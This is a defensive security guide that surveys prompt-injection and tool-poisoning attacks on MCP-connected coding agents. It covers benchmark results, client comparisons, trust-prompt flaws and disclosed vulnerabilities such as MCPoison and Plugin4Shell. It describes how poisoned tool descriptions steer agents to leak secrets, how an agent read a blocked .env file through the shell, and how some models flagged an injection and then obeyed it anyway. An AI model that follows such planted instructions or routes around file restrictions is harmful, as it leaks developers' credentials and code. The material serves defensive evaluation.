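*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick test for the risk of data theft. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. GitHub's MCP server had all three because it could read public issues filed by an attacker, read private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed their contents. More often, a developer creates this combination unknowingly by connecting one server that reads private data and another that can post messages.

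A coding agent with third-party tools usually meets the first two conditions from the start, because it works on private source code and reads tool definitions written by outsiders. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his blog, Willison argues that the third condition, a way to send data out, is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

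It is hard to list every way data can leave, since any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image. Restrictions on reading can also have gaps, because a file blocked in one tool may be readable through another. Willison relays a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding editor, whose file tools blocked access to a project's `.env` file. The model read the file with a shell command instead. The browser tool's default list of allowed sites included one where anyone can set up an address and record the requests sent to it. An inventory organised by tool would have marked `.env` as protected, so it is safer to list the tools that can reach each file or credential.

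The trifecta identifies agents that can be used to steal data, but an agent that doesn't meet all three conditions can still do serious damage. An agent needs only hostile text and permission to write files to delete a project or add a hidden flaw to source code. It doesn't need private data or an outgoing channel. In the 2025 tests, instructions aimed at destruction or disruption succeeded more often than those aimed at sending data out.

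Blocking the agent's network access may only delay a theft. To test whether restricting the terminal would stop their attacks, Liu and colleagues changed the hostile text so that the agent would write the command into a source file. In 277 of 314 tests (88.2%), the resulting file contained the malicious pattern. Such a command can run later, when the developer starts the program or a CI runner tests it, perhaps with network access and credentials that the agent never had. The inventory should therefore record who or what will run the files the agent can change, and where.

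### A worked example

Suppose an agent on a laptop has the following:

- a file tool that can read and edit the project folder only
- a shell that runs any command under the developer's account, with network access and saved Git credentials
- a remote issue-tracker server that can read tickets and post comments that outsiders can see
- a local server for searching logs, which runs outside any sandbox

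The hostile text may come from a ticket or from the log server's tool descriptions. Assume that the tracker's operator is honest, that only the client can use the tracker login, and that no approval prompt stops anything. The table shows what could still happen during the session after removing one permission:

| Leak or change | No shell | Shell without network | Tracker read-only | No log server |
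|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends an SSH key to an outsider | Gone | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Agent sends private source code to an outsider | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Agent wipes or damages project files | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Agent hides a flaw in the source code | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Agent pushes code to the team's repository | Gone | Gone | Remains | Remains |
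| Agent posts a false comment on a ticket | Remains | Remains | Gone | Remains |
| Log server's own code steals a key or source code | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |
| Log server's own code changes files or pushes code | Remains | Remains | Remains | Gone |

Removing the shell protects the SSH key from a misled agent, because the file tool cannot leave the project folder, but the log server's own code can still open the key directly. Removing the file tool instead would not change the table, since the shell can read and edit the same files.

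The source code can leak through either the shell or a tracker comment, so the developer would have to block both. If the log server's author might be hostile, the developer would also have to remove or confine that server, because the agent could pass code to it as an argument. If the tracker's operator were hostile too, code could leak even through a read-only tracker, since a search query can contain stolen text.

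Damage to the project remains a risk in every column, because an agent that can edit code can also break it. Backups and code review have to address that risk. For credentials the agent needs, Willison recommends non-production accounts with strict spending limits, which reduce what a thief can do with a stolen key.

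## Choosing a model and a client from test results

The agent's access limits how much harm a poisoned tool description can do, but how often the description works depends on the model that reads it and on the client, which can block a call or show it to the developer. Researchers have tested both models and clients since 2025. The attack success rates they report range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because the studies counted different things as a success.

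### The first large benchmark

Wang and colleagues published the MCPTox benchmark in August 2025. Its 45 servers offer 353 tools, and each of its 1,348 test cases pairs an ordinary request with one poisoned tool. The researchers gave the model the poisoned definition and the server's genuine tools, sent the request, and recorded which tools the model tried to call and with what arguments. An attack counted as successful only if the model misused a genuine tool.

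Across 20 model set-ups, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, followed by Microsoft's Phi-4 with 70.2%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request, so the developer got no warning that the tool was hostile.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attributed to those models following instructions better. Their evidence comes mainly from one family, Alibaba's Qwen3. Its 32-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and switching on the smaller model's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 14% to 41.8%. The effect is large, but one family is weak evidence for a general rule, and three of the worst performers, o1-mini, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini,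 were small models even by 2025 standards.

The rates are now out of date, but the finding about capability would still matter if it held, because developers would have to choose between a good coding agent and a safe one.

### A test with real tools and a planted secret

Shaikh and Montaruli ran a larger test in July 2026 and published it in November. They tested 18 models in 12 setups, made up of 11 agent frameworks and, for comparison, a direct connection to OpenAI's API. A framework is a code library for building agents, and it passes tool definitions from MCP servers to the model. With 45 attack scenarios, this made 9,720 combinations, of which 9,215 gave a valid result.

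In each run, the agent had access to a legitimate MCP server, with tools for files and web requests, and a malicious one that carried the attack. The working folder held a canary, a fake secret whose appearance elsewhere would reveal a leak. The researchers monitored an address that stood in for the attacker's. The agent then received a harmless request and actually ran its tools. Afterwards, the researchers searched its tool calls for the secret, the address or a read of the planted file, and checked whether the address had received any requests.

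They counted a case as vulnerable if either check found something. By that measure the attack success rate was 22.9%, but the evidence behind it varied in strength:

| Strongest evidence in the case | Cases | Share of valid cases |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a call that the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the monitored address | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| A request reached the address without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
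| The secret reached the address | 255 | 2.8% |
| All vulnerable cases | 2,113 | 22.9% |

In 742 cases the agent contacted the attacker's address, and in about a third of those it delivered the secret. The 22.9% figure is the better guide to how often a model obeys hostile text. The 2.8% figure covers only completed thefts in this experiment and is probably too low an estimate for real attacks. In 1,067 of the 1,371 cases without network contact, the agent put the monitored address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing on. A real attacker would run that server and would already have whatever the agent had put in the call. In another 290 cases the agent read the planted file, which is the first half of a theft.

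In MCPTox, by contrast, a call to the poisoned tool counts as a failed attack, and such calls made up 18.9% of the failures. Rates from the two studies therefore can't be ranked together. DeepSeek-R1's rate was above 60% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the newer test, perhaps because the model rarely completed tool calls of any kind in the newer set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model finishes an ordinary task, so a low rate can mean that a model resists attacks or that it completes few tasks.

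The success rates also differed by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Vulnerable | Valid cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding, which steers the values the agent fills in | 108 | 208 | 51.9% |
| Instructions in a tool's description | 1,460 | 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy, in which the agent uses its own permissions for the attacker | 161 | 627 | 25.7% |
| Hostile text in annotations | 50 | 206 | 24.3% |
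| Memory poisoning, in which hostile text stays in the agent's memory | 118 | 1,025 | 11.5% |
| False claims of authority in the protocol | 7 | 210 | 3.3% |
| Hidden Unicode characters | 0 | 209 | 0.0% |

Parameter binding has the highest rate, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that wrong arguments were the most successful form of attack. But one scenario, run through every framework and model, gives at most 216 cases, so the 51.9% rests on a single scenario, as do the other rates based on about 200 cases. Most of the evidence concerns descriptions, but attacks through annotations worked almost as well in the one scenario that used them, so a reviewer should read annotations too. An unexplained passage in a foreign language is also a reason to reject a tool, because descriptions that switched language and presented the theft as a compliance duty succeeded in 66.0% of cases.

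### Newer models improved at Anthropic but not at Mistral

The choice of model made far more difference than anything else in the test:

| Model | Vulnerable | Valid cases | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
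| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
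| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The top three models had two, eight and ten vulnerable cases, too few to rank them against one another. Fable 5's rate excludes 68 cases, in two frameworks, in which the provider's content filter rejected the request before the model produced any output. The attacks failed in those cases, but the developer's task would fail too.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones. Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 all stayed below 2%, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were above 12%. At Mistral, the rate doubled from Large 2 to Large 3. Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, also did worse than the much smaller Ministral 3 14B.

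Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that a provider's investment in alignment, the training that shapes how a model behaves, predicts the model's resistance to attacks better than its size or release date. They infer this from the pattern of results and did not examine any company's training. They say differences in how models split and process text may also contribute. They based their scenarios on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks during training. Such a model would resist known attacks better than new ones.

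MCPTox's finding is therefore not a general rule, because the three most resistant models here are far more capable than any it tested. Its explanation may still be right, though. Skill at following instructions would make a model more likely to follow hostile ones unless its maker trains against them, and Mistral's results would fit that.

Refusals have become more common as well. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 cases, citing the poisoned description. But a model that recognises an attack may still carry it out. In four of Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. If the client runs calls without asking, the developer has no time to act on such a warning.

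When the researchers repeated the whole test, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the verdict changed for about one combination in 15. A single trial with one model is therefore weak evidence.

### What the framework adds

The frameworks did almost nothing to stop the attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli read their code and found that every one passes tool descriptions to the model unchecked. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the bare connection to OpenAI's API was among them at 25.3%. A chi-squared test, which compares such differences with what chance would produce, gave p = 0.91: chance alone would usually produce differences at least this large. (The researchers treat the test as descriptive, because all the frameworks faced the same models and scenarios.)

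Three frameworks fell outside that range, none of them because of a deliberate defence:

- AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completes the outgoing call that the hostile text asks for. The model still writes the call, and another set-up might carry it out, so Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a hardened choice.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6%. It refuses to register two tools with the same name, which blocked 250 cases in which the hostile server had reused an honest tool's name. Without those cases its rate would be 25.0%.
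- smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers think that safety training on structured tool definitions carries over poorly to that format.

Rejecting duplicate names is a sensible rule, even though Pydantic AI did not adopt it to stop this attack. The test may also understate how much some other frameworks would do about duplicates. For five of them, the researchers' own code merged the two servers' tool lists and kept the hostile version of any duplicate, because the frameworks' adapters would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools.

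*Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a paper on defences around a single agent, cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But the effect can be larger for particular models than it is on average. The gap between the best and worst of Shaikh and Montaruli's nine similar frameworks was about 10 percentage points for a typical model and 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. The choice of framework can therefore matter a lot to someone who has to use a weak model.

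### Five reports, five rejections

Shaikh and Montaruli reported the weaknesses they found to four organisations before publishing, in five separate reports. The organisations rejected all five:

| Recipient | Subject of the report | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the MCP SDK | Tool definitions that change after approval | The application should review tool calls |
| LangChain | Unchecked text from MCP servers | The library should pass the text on exactly as it receives it |
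| LangChain | Tool inputs that skip a check against their schema | The software works as intended |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changes to a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | Users should vet a third-party server as they would any other outside service |

AG2 is a community fork of Microsoft's AutoGen, a separate project that was not among the 12 set-ups. Deepset did agree to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

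The researchers answer that the trust Microsoft and deepset assume often doesn't exist. Developers install servers from public packages or receive them in shared configuration files, so an attacker only has to publish a server that somebody installs. The researchers also object that responsibility passes from one layer to the next until only the model is left, and no provider guarantees that its model will resist injection. A model update could change the measured rates without anyone noticing.

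LangChain's argument is reasonable for checks on content, because honest descriptions also contain instructions and the researchers' own pattern-based scanner rejected fewer than half of their scenarios. It is weaker for checks on changed definitions, because a program can compare two versions of a text without judging what either means. Until the vendors change their position, anyone building on these frameworks has to add both checks.

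### Seven clients, four attacks

Most developers use a finished client rather than choosing a framework. A client can add approval prompts, filters and a sandbox, so framework test results don't apply to it directly. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, give the full results of the November 2025 test in which Cursor's agent passed on the contents of two private files. They ran four attacks on seven clients and rated each outcome as safe if the client prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it went through undetected.

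| Client and version | Model | Reading private files | Logging all tool use | Deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, by default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
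| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

In total, 16 outcomes were safe, seven were partial and five were unsafe. Four of the unsafe outcomes were in Cursor. Each outcome is a single verdict, not a rate. Sonnet 4.5 failed in about one in seven cases in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, so a test with only four attacks could easily miss a weakness in a client that uses it.

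Some of the ratings are also weaker evidence of resistance to hostile text than they seem. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because, according to the researchers, a terminal can't show links that hide their address. In the script test, Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly told to, though both rejected obviously suspicious addresses. A developer may want an agent that runs scripts on request, so the result is more a sign of a missing safeguard than of a successful deception.

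Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure of the seven clients. The verdict on Cline is odd, because it ran the remote script and their own review of earlier reports had rated it high-risk. However, Cline was the only client that displayed every parameter clearly and the only one with a full log of tool calls, and its warnings explained what was wrong. Those features help an attentive user, but they don't stop Cline from running a remote script.

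Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions at registration. Cline and Gemini CLI did a little checking, but not systematically. The researchers did not test the clients' sandboxes and compared them using documentation.

Because the clients didn't all use the same model, the test can't separate the client's effect from the model's. Cursor's four failures may come from its design, from whichever model it selected, or from both. Among the clients that used Sonnet 4.5, only Claude Code fell short in the file-reading test, so something besides the model must have affected the result. The clients' standing instructions and file permissions are likely causes.

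All of these versions are more than a year old, and Huang and colleagues record no replies from the vendors. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes a different prompt for trusting a project folder in newer versions of Claude Code (2.1 and later). The table is therefore most useful as a list of things to check in a current client, and is a poor reason to reject Cursor or trust Claude Desktop today.

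### The same model in different coding agents

An earlier test changed the model within each client and so gives a clearer view of how the two interact. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, tested six coding agents and a chatbot, with ten attempts for most combinations of client, model and attack. All six coding agents ran an unwanted command in at least one configuration. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded when hostile text appeared in both a tool's description and its result:

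| Client | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Cursor | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Trae | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Windsurf | Not available | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Code | Not available | 9 | Not available |

Attacks on GPT-5 failed every time in Cline but succeeded nine times out of ten in Cursor. A developer who knew only that GPT-5 was the safer model would have badly underestimated the risk in Cursor. The hostile text differed somewhat between clients, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Ten attempts is also a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

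Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the older 3.7 in every client that offered both. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the newer model's greater ability to complete complex tasks, and Wang and colleagues made a similar argument that summer. Anthropic's later models reversed the trend, so a developer in 2025 could not reliably judge a model's safety by how new it was.

In one Claude Code case, a separate checking model flagged a command as unsafe, but its verdict was only advisory and the main model went ahead. If a vendor advertises a safety check, it is worth finding out whether the check can block an action or only warn about it.

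### Attackers who keep trying

In the large tests, the researchers wrote the hostile text in advance and gave the same text to every model. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, because they did not tune their attacks to any particular defence. A real attacker needs to succeed only once and can change the wording after each failure.

Prompt injection succeeds more often when attackers can try repeatedly, according to figures Anthropic published from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark covers prompt injection in general, not only tool metadata. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 0.5% to 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Decoder gives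 2.8% for Fable 5. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, but Shaikh and Montaruli's independent test ranks Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the same order.

The environment an agent works in can matter as much as the number of times an attacker tries. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A good coding score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist attacks when it also controls a browser or desktop.

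Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) studied attempts to obtain harmful answers from the same two models. Requests in a fixed disguise almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

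Defences in the client can add to the model's own resistance. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success rates fall to about zero when Opus 5 is combined with injection probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode. This is Anthropic's claim about its own product, and it may not hold in every setting, since safeguards had a much weaker effect on Opus 4.6.

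### Making the choice

A developer can use these results in the following order:

1. Write down the exact model and client versions under consideration. If the client switches models automatically, fix the model or judge the client by the weakest one it may use. A name without a date can also come to mean a different version, as Shaikh and Montaruli warn for eight of the models they tested.
2. Rule out models that did badly in a recent tool-poisoning test. A gap such as 2% against 40% is meaningful, while one such as 0.4% against 1.5% is not. Treat a model without a published result as unknown, because neither its size nor its maker's previous model is a reliable guide.
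3. Compare what the remaining clients do when the model fails. The most useful features are approval prompts that show every argument in full, checks that can block a call, a sandbox that covers the tools in use, and a complete log.
4. Make sure the agent still gets its work done. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), hostile text in files, emails and web pages succeeded in 16.7% of cases against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and in 23.3% against Codex with GPT-5.4. With 30 cases, that is five against seven. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of the tasks and Codex 70.0%, so Codex may be the better choice for someone who can limit the damage in other ways.
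5. Test the chosen combination before giving it real credentials. Wang and colleagues' benchmark is available for Inspect, an open-source testing framework, though the code comes from an outside author and needs a review first. *MCP-SafetyBench* adds tasks that run over several turns, including repository management, which the single-turn tests leave out.

The model usually deserves more weight than the client. Suppose a developer can use Opus 4.8 in a client that blocks nothing, or Sonnet 4.5 in a client with good approval prompts. At the rates Shaikh and Montaruli measured, 1,000 poisoned tasks would lead to about 15 failures with Opus 4.8 and 145 with Sonnet 4.5. The second client would have to stop about nine in ten of Sonnet 4.5's failures to match Opus 4.8. A tired developer clicking through prompts is unlikely to stop that many, but a sandbox without network access might, at least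 for attacks that send data out through the shell.

When an employer or a budget determines the model, the developer can compensate for a weak one by connecting fewer third-party servers and not giving the agent access to credentials.

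## Approving servers that come with a repository or plugin

A model that resists malicious instructions still can't stop a local server that starts before the model has read anything. Coding agents start such servers when a developer opens a project, and sometimes after a plugin update, often with an approval prompt that doesn't show what will run. The developer's approval is then the main safeguard, so its scope and duration matter.

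### From a project file to a running program

Suppose a developer downloads an unfamiliar open-source project whose folder contains this `.mcp.json` file:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "tracker": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/tracker-mcp@2.4.1"]
    }
  }
}
```

The command and its arguments determine what runs. The label `tracker` has no effect on this and can be any text the file's author chooses. Here `npx` fetches a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and runs it. The `-y` flag skips npx's installation prompt, and the number at the end selects the package version.

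When the developer starts Claude Code in this folder, the following happens:

1. Claude Code shows a trust prompt for the folder.
2. The developer accepts, and Claude Code reads the project's settings and its list of servers.
3. Claude Code runs the command of each approved local server.
4. Claude Code requests each server's tool list and passes the definitions to the model.

A malicious program can steal keys at step 3, when the model has received nothing and so has made no mistake. In Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), the researcher Kev Breen reports that Claude Code ran a project's server command before the user had even signed in. (RCE stands for remote code execution, an attacker's ability to run commands on someone else's machine.)

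According to Anthropic's documentation, a repository's server should still be awaiting approval between steps 2 and 3, but a hostile repository's author can supply that approval.

### What four trust prompts disclosed

Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, examined this in four command-line agents. According to Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, which came out in May 2026, a hostile repository could get its own server approved and running in all four with a single press of Enter. The prompts differed mainly in how much they told the developer:

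| Client | Mentions MCP servers | Lists them by name | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI's prompt was the most informative, but it identified servers only by name, which is weak evidence of what they do. An attacker can name a server "linter", and a developer would have to open the file to see the command it runs.

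Utevsky studied Claude Code most closely, in version 2.1.129. A repository can contain a settings file, `.claude/settings.json`, with two settings that approve servers. `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every server in the project's `.mcp.json`, and `enabledMcpjsonServers` approves those it names. The developer decides whether to trust the folder but not whether to approve these servers, because the repository's author has already approved them in the settings file. A third setting, `permissions.allow`, can approve particular tool calls in advance, but it is less direct because the model still has to make the call.

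The prompt in that version began "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?", followed by a statement that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". A local server isn't confined to the project folder, so the wording understated the permission. Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that `.mcp.json` could run code and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off.

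Anthropic declined the report. Its position is that accepting the trust prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration, so a server that starts afterwards crosses no boundary. In October 2025, Anthropic did fix an earlier flaw in which servers started before the prompt appeared, by making them wait. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes that flaw and others in Claude Code that let project files run commands when a developer opened a repository.

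Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that developers can't consent to something the prompt doesn't mention. It also objects that Claude Code gives no red warning about settings that start a stranger's program, though it does give one when a repository's settings try to turn on `bypassPermissions`, which lets the agent use its built-in tools without asking. That warning has "No, exit" as the default. Anthropic answers that the two kinds of setting work on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence.

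Adversa AI has the stronger argument. With `bypassPermissions`, the model would still have to take a harmful action, while a hostile server can do harm after the prompt without any further decision by anyone. The prompt could also be worded better, since Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Anthropic's own older prompt all mentioned MCP.

### Automated runs without a prompt

The consent argument fails when nobody is present to consent. Claude Code runs on CI runners in a non-interactive mode that has no trust prompt, and Phoenix Security reports that Anthropic confirmed this is intentional.

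Adversa AI tested this on a GitHub Actions runner, using the official add-on that runs Claude Code in GitHub workflows. The researchers planted a fake secret among the runner's environment variables and put a hostile server in the repository's `.mcp.json`. Seconds after the workflow started, their collection address received all the environment variables, including the fake secret. They didn't need a settings file, because the add-on itself approved every project server.

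An outsider who can open a pull request can propose a change to `.mcp.json`, and the server defined in that change starts if a workflow runs the agent on the pull request's branch.

### The flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action

Anthropic did accept one case of this kind as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-47751, in the same add-on, `claude-code-action`. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), the flaw arose because the action checked out the pull request's branch, read `.mcp.json` from it, and enabled every server listed there. To exploit it, an attacker had to open a pull request, and either a privileged user or an automatic trigger had to start Claude on it. A project member could set off the attack with an ordinary comment asking Claude to review a stranger's contribution.

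The advisory rates the severity as medium (5.3 out of 10). That seems low for a repository whose workflow holds a publishing token, though the need for a trigger reduces the risk.

Tenable, a security company, sent its report to Anthropic on 12 February 2026, according to its advisory *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). An automated reply the next day classified the report as a configuration issue, but Anthropic reopened it after Tenable objected and confirmed a fix on 24 March. The OSV advisory lists the fix in version 1.0.74 and Tenable's lists it in 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 or later is the safer choice.

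Workflows that refer to the action by a moving label such as `v1` received the fix automatically, while those pinned to an older version remain vulnerable until someone updates them. Adversa AI recommends pinning the action to one commit, which prevents unexpected changes but requires someone to follow the security notices. In May, six weeks after the fix, Adversa AI still described the action as enabling project servers automatically. Upgrading is therefore necessary, but it doesn't justify running the agent on outsiders' branches with secrets present.

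### Approvals that outlast the approved command

A developer may read a launch configuration carefully, approve it, and still run something else a week later. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe such a flaw in Cursor, which they named MCPoison. Cursor asked for approval the first time it met a server in a project's files, but it tied that approval to the server's name. The researchers, who work for Check Point, tested what followed from this:

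1. They committed an entry with a harmless command to a shared repository.
2. The victim opened the project and approved the server.
3. They kept the name and replaced the command with one that gave them remote control of the machine.
4. The victim synchronised the repository, and Cursor ran the new command without asking.

Cursor ran it again every time the victim opened the project, so one approval gave the attacker lasting access. According to Cursor's advisory, which The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes, the attacker needed write access to the shared repository or access to the victim's machine to change the file. A hostile colleague, or anyone who had stolen a colleague's login, would have write access. According to Tenable, nobody exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

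Check Point reported MCPoison on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In Charikov and colleagues' tests of that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

Claude Code's trust prompt has a similar gap, which Breen demonstrated in August 2026. In his example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusted the project's folder months ago. A stranger opens a pull request that adds a `.mcp.json` file with a server called `playwright`, the name of a popular browser-testing tool. The maintainer switches to that branch and opens Claude Code to review the change. Claude Code runs the server's command before the maintainer types anything.

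Breen's branch contained a new server, whereas MCPoison changed one the victim had already approved. Anthropic's reply to Breen covers both cases. Anthropic told him the behaviour was "working as designed", because trust in a folder extends to configuration that arrives later, including on other branches. It said the prompt isn't meant to protect against malicious changes to a trusted repository, and compared the behaviour with Workspace Trust in VS Code, which also doesn't ask again when a developer pulls new content.

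It is unclear why the command in Breen's post ran. The post doesn't mention a settings file that approved the server, so by Anthropic's documentation Claude Code should have held it as pending. thespacelab.tv's *Anthropic Claude Code RCE Flaw Can Turn Pull Requests Into an Attack* (2026) also notes that Anthropic says in its security guidance that new MCP servers require trust verification. Anthropic did not dispute in its reply that the command ran. Developers should therefore not count on a second prompt in a folder they have trusted.

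Breen proposes that the client store a hash, a short value computed from a file's exact content, for every configuration file that can run code. If a hash has changed the next time the client starts, the client would withdraw trust, name the changed file and ask the user for approval again. He concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes, and that some users would approve the extra prompts without reading them.

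Anthropic's rule has some merit because it is simple and matches an editor that many developers know, and because someone who builds or tests a stranger's branch will run the stranger's code anyway. But a maintainer often opens the agent to find out whether a branch is safe to run, and by then the server has started. Trusting one's own project is also a much smaller commitment than trusting every branch anyone proposes for it. Cursor's fix shows that a client can ask for approval again after each change, so Breen's proposal looks practical even if it won't stop every attack.

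### Plugins and Plugin4Shell

A plugin can add a server to a project that has no `.mcp.json`, and this is becoming more common. In August 2026, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and three other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, an open format that bundles MCP servers and skills into one installable package, according to Digital Magazin's *GitHub Agent Plugins 1.0*. Three months later, GitHub gave administrators a setting that limits Copilot to MCP servers, hooks and other additions that come from plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. An organisation that uses this setting blocks servers that come with a repository but depends more on the integrity of its plugins.

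The user approves a plugin once, at installation. Red Hat (2026) warns in its guidance on Claude Code plugins that every component has the user's full permissions and that one component can call another. A skill may call a script, which may then call an MCP server, without the user approving each step. Red Hat also describes updates with no fixed version or content check, so a user who reinstalls gets whatever is in the repository at that moment.

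Plugin marketplaces try to prevent such surprises by pinning each plugin to one commit, a saved state of the project that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. The marketplace reviews that commit and records its hash, and the agent is supposed to install exactly that commit.

Researchers at the security company AIR found that four agents requested the right hash but never checked what they received. They published the flaw as Plugin4Shell on 17 September 2026 (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the pinned hash and make it the default, as ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains. Git could then deliver that branch instead of the reviewed commit, and the agent would report success. Gemini CLI lacked the same check, although the attack took a slightly different form. Comparing the delivered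 commit's hash with the pinned one would have exposed the swap.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) gives the state of the four products at disclosure:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix, because Google has retired it and recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

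Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved a plugin's pin to a newer commit, the swapped code could therefore reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without them clicking anything.

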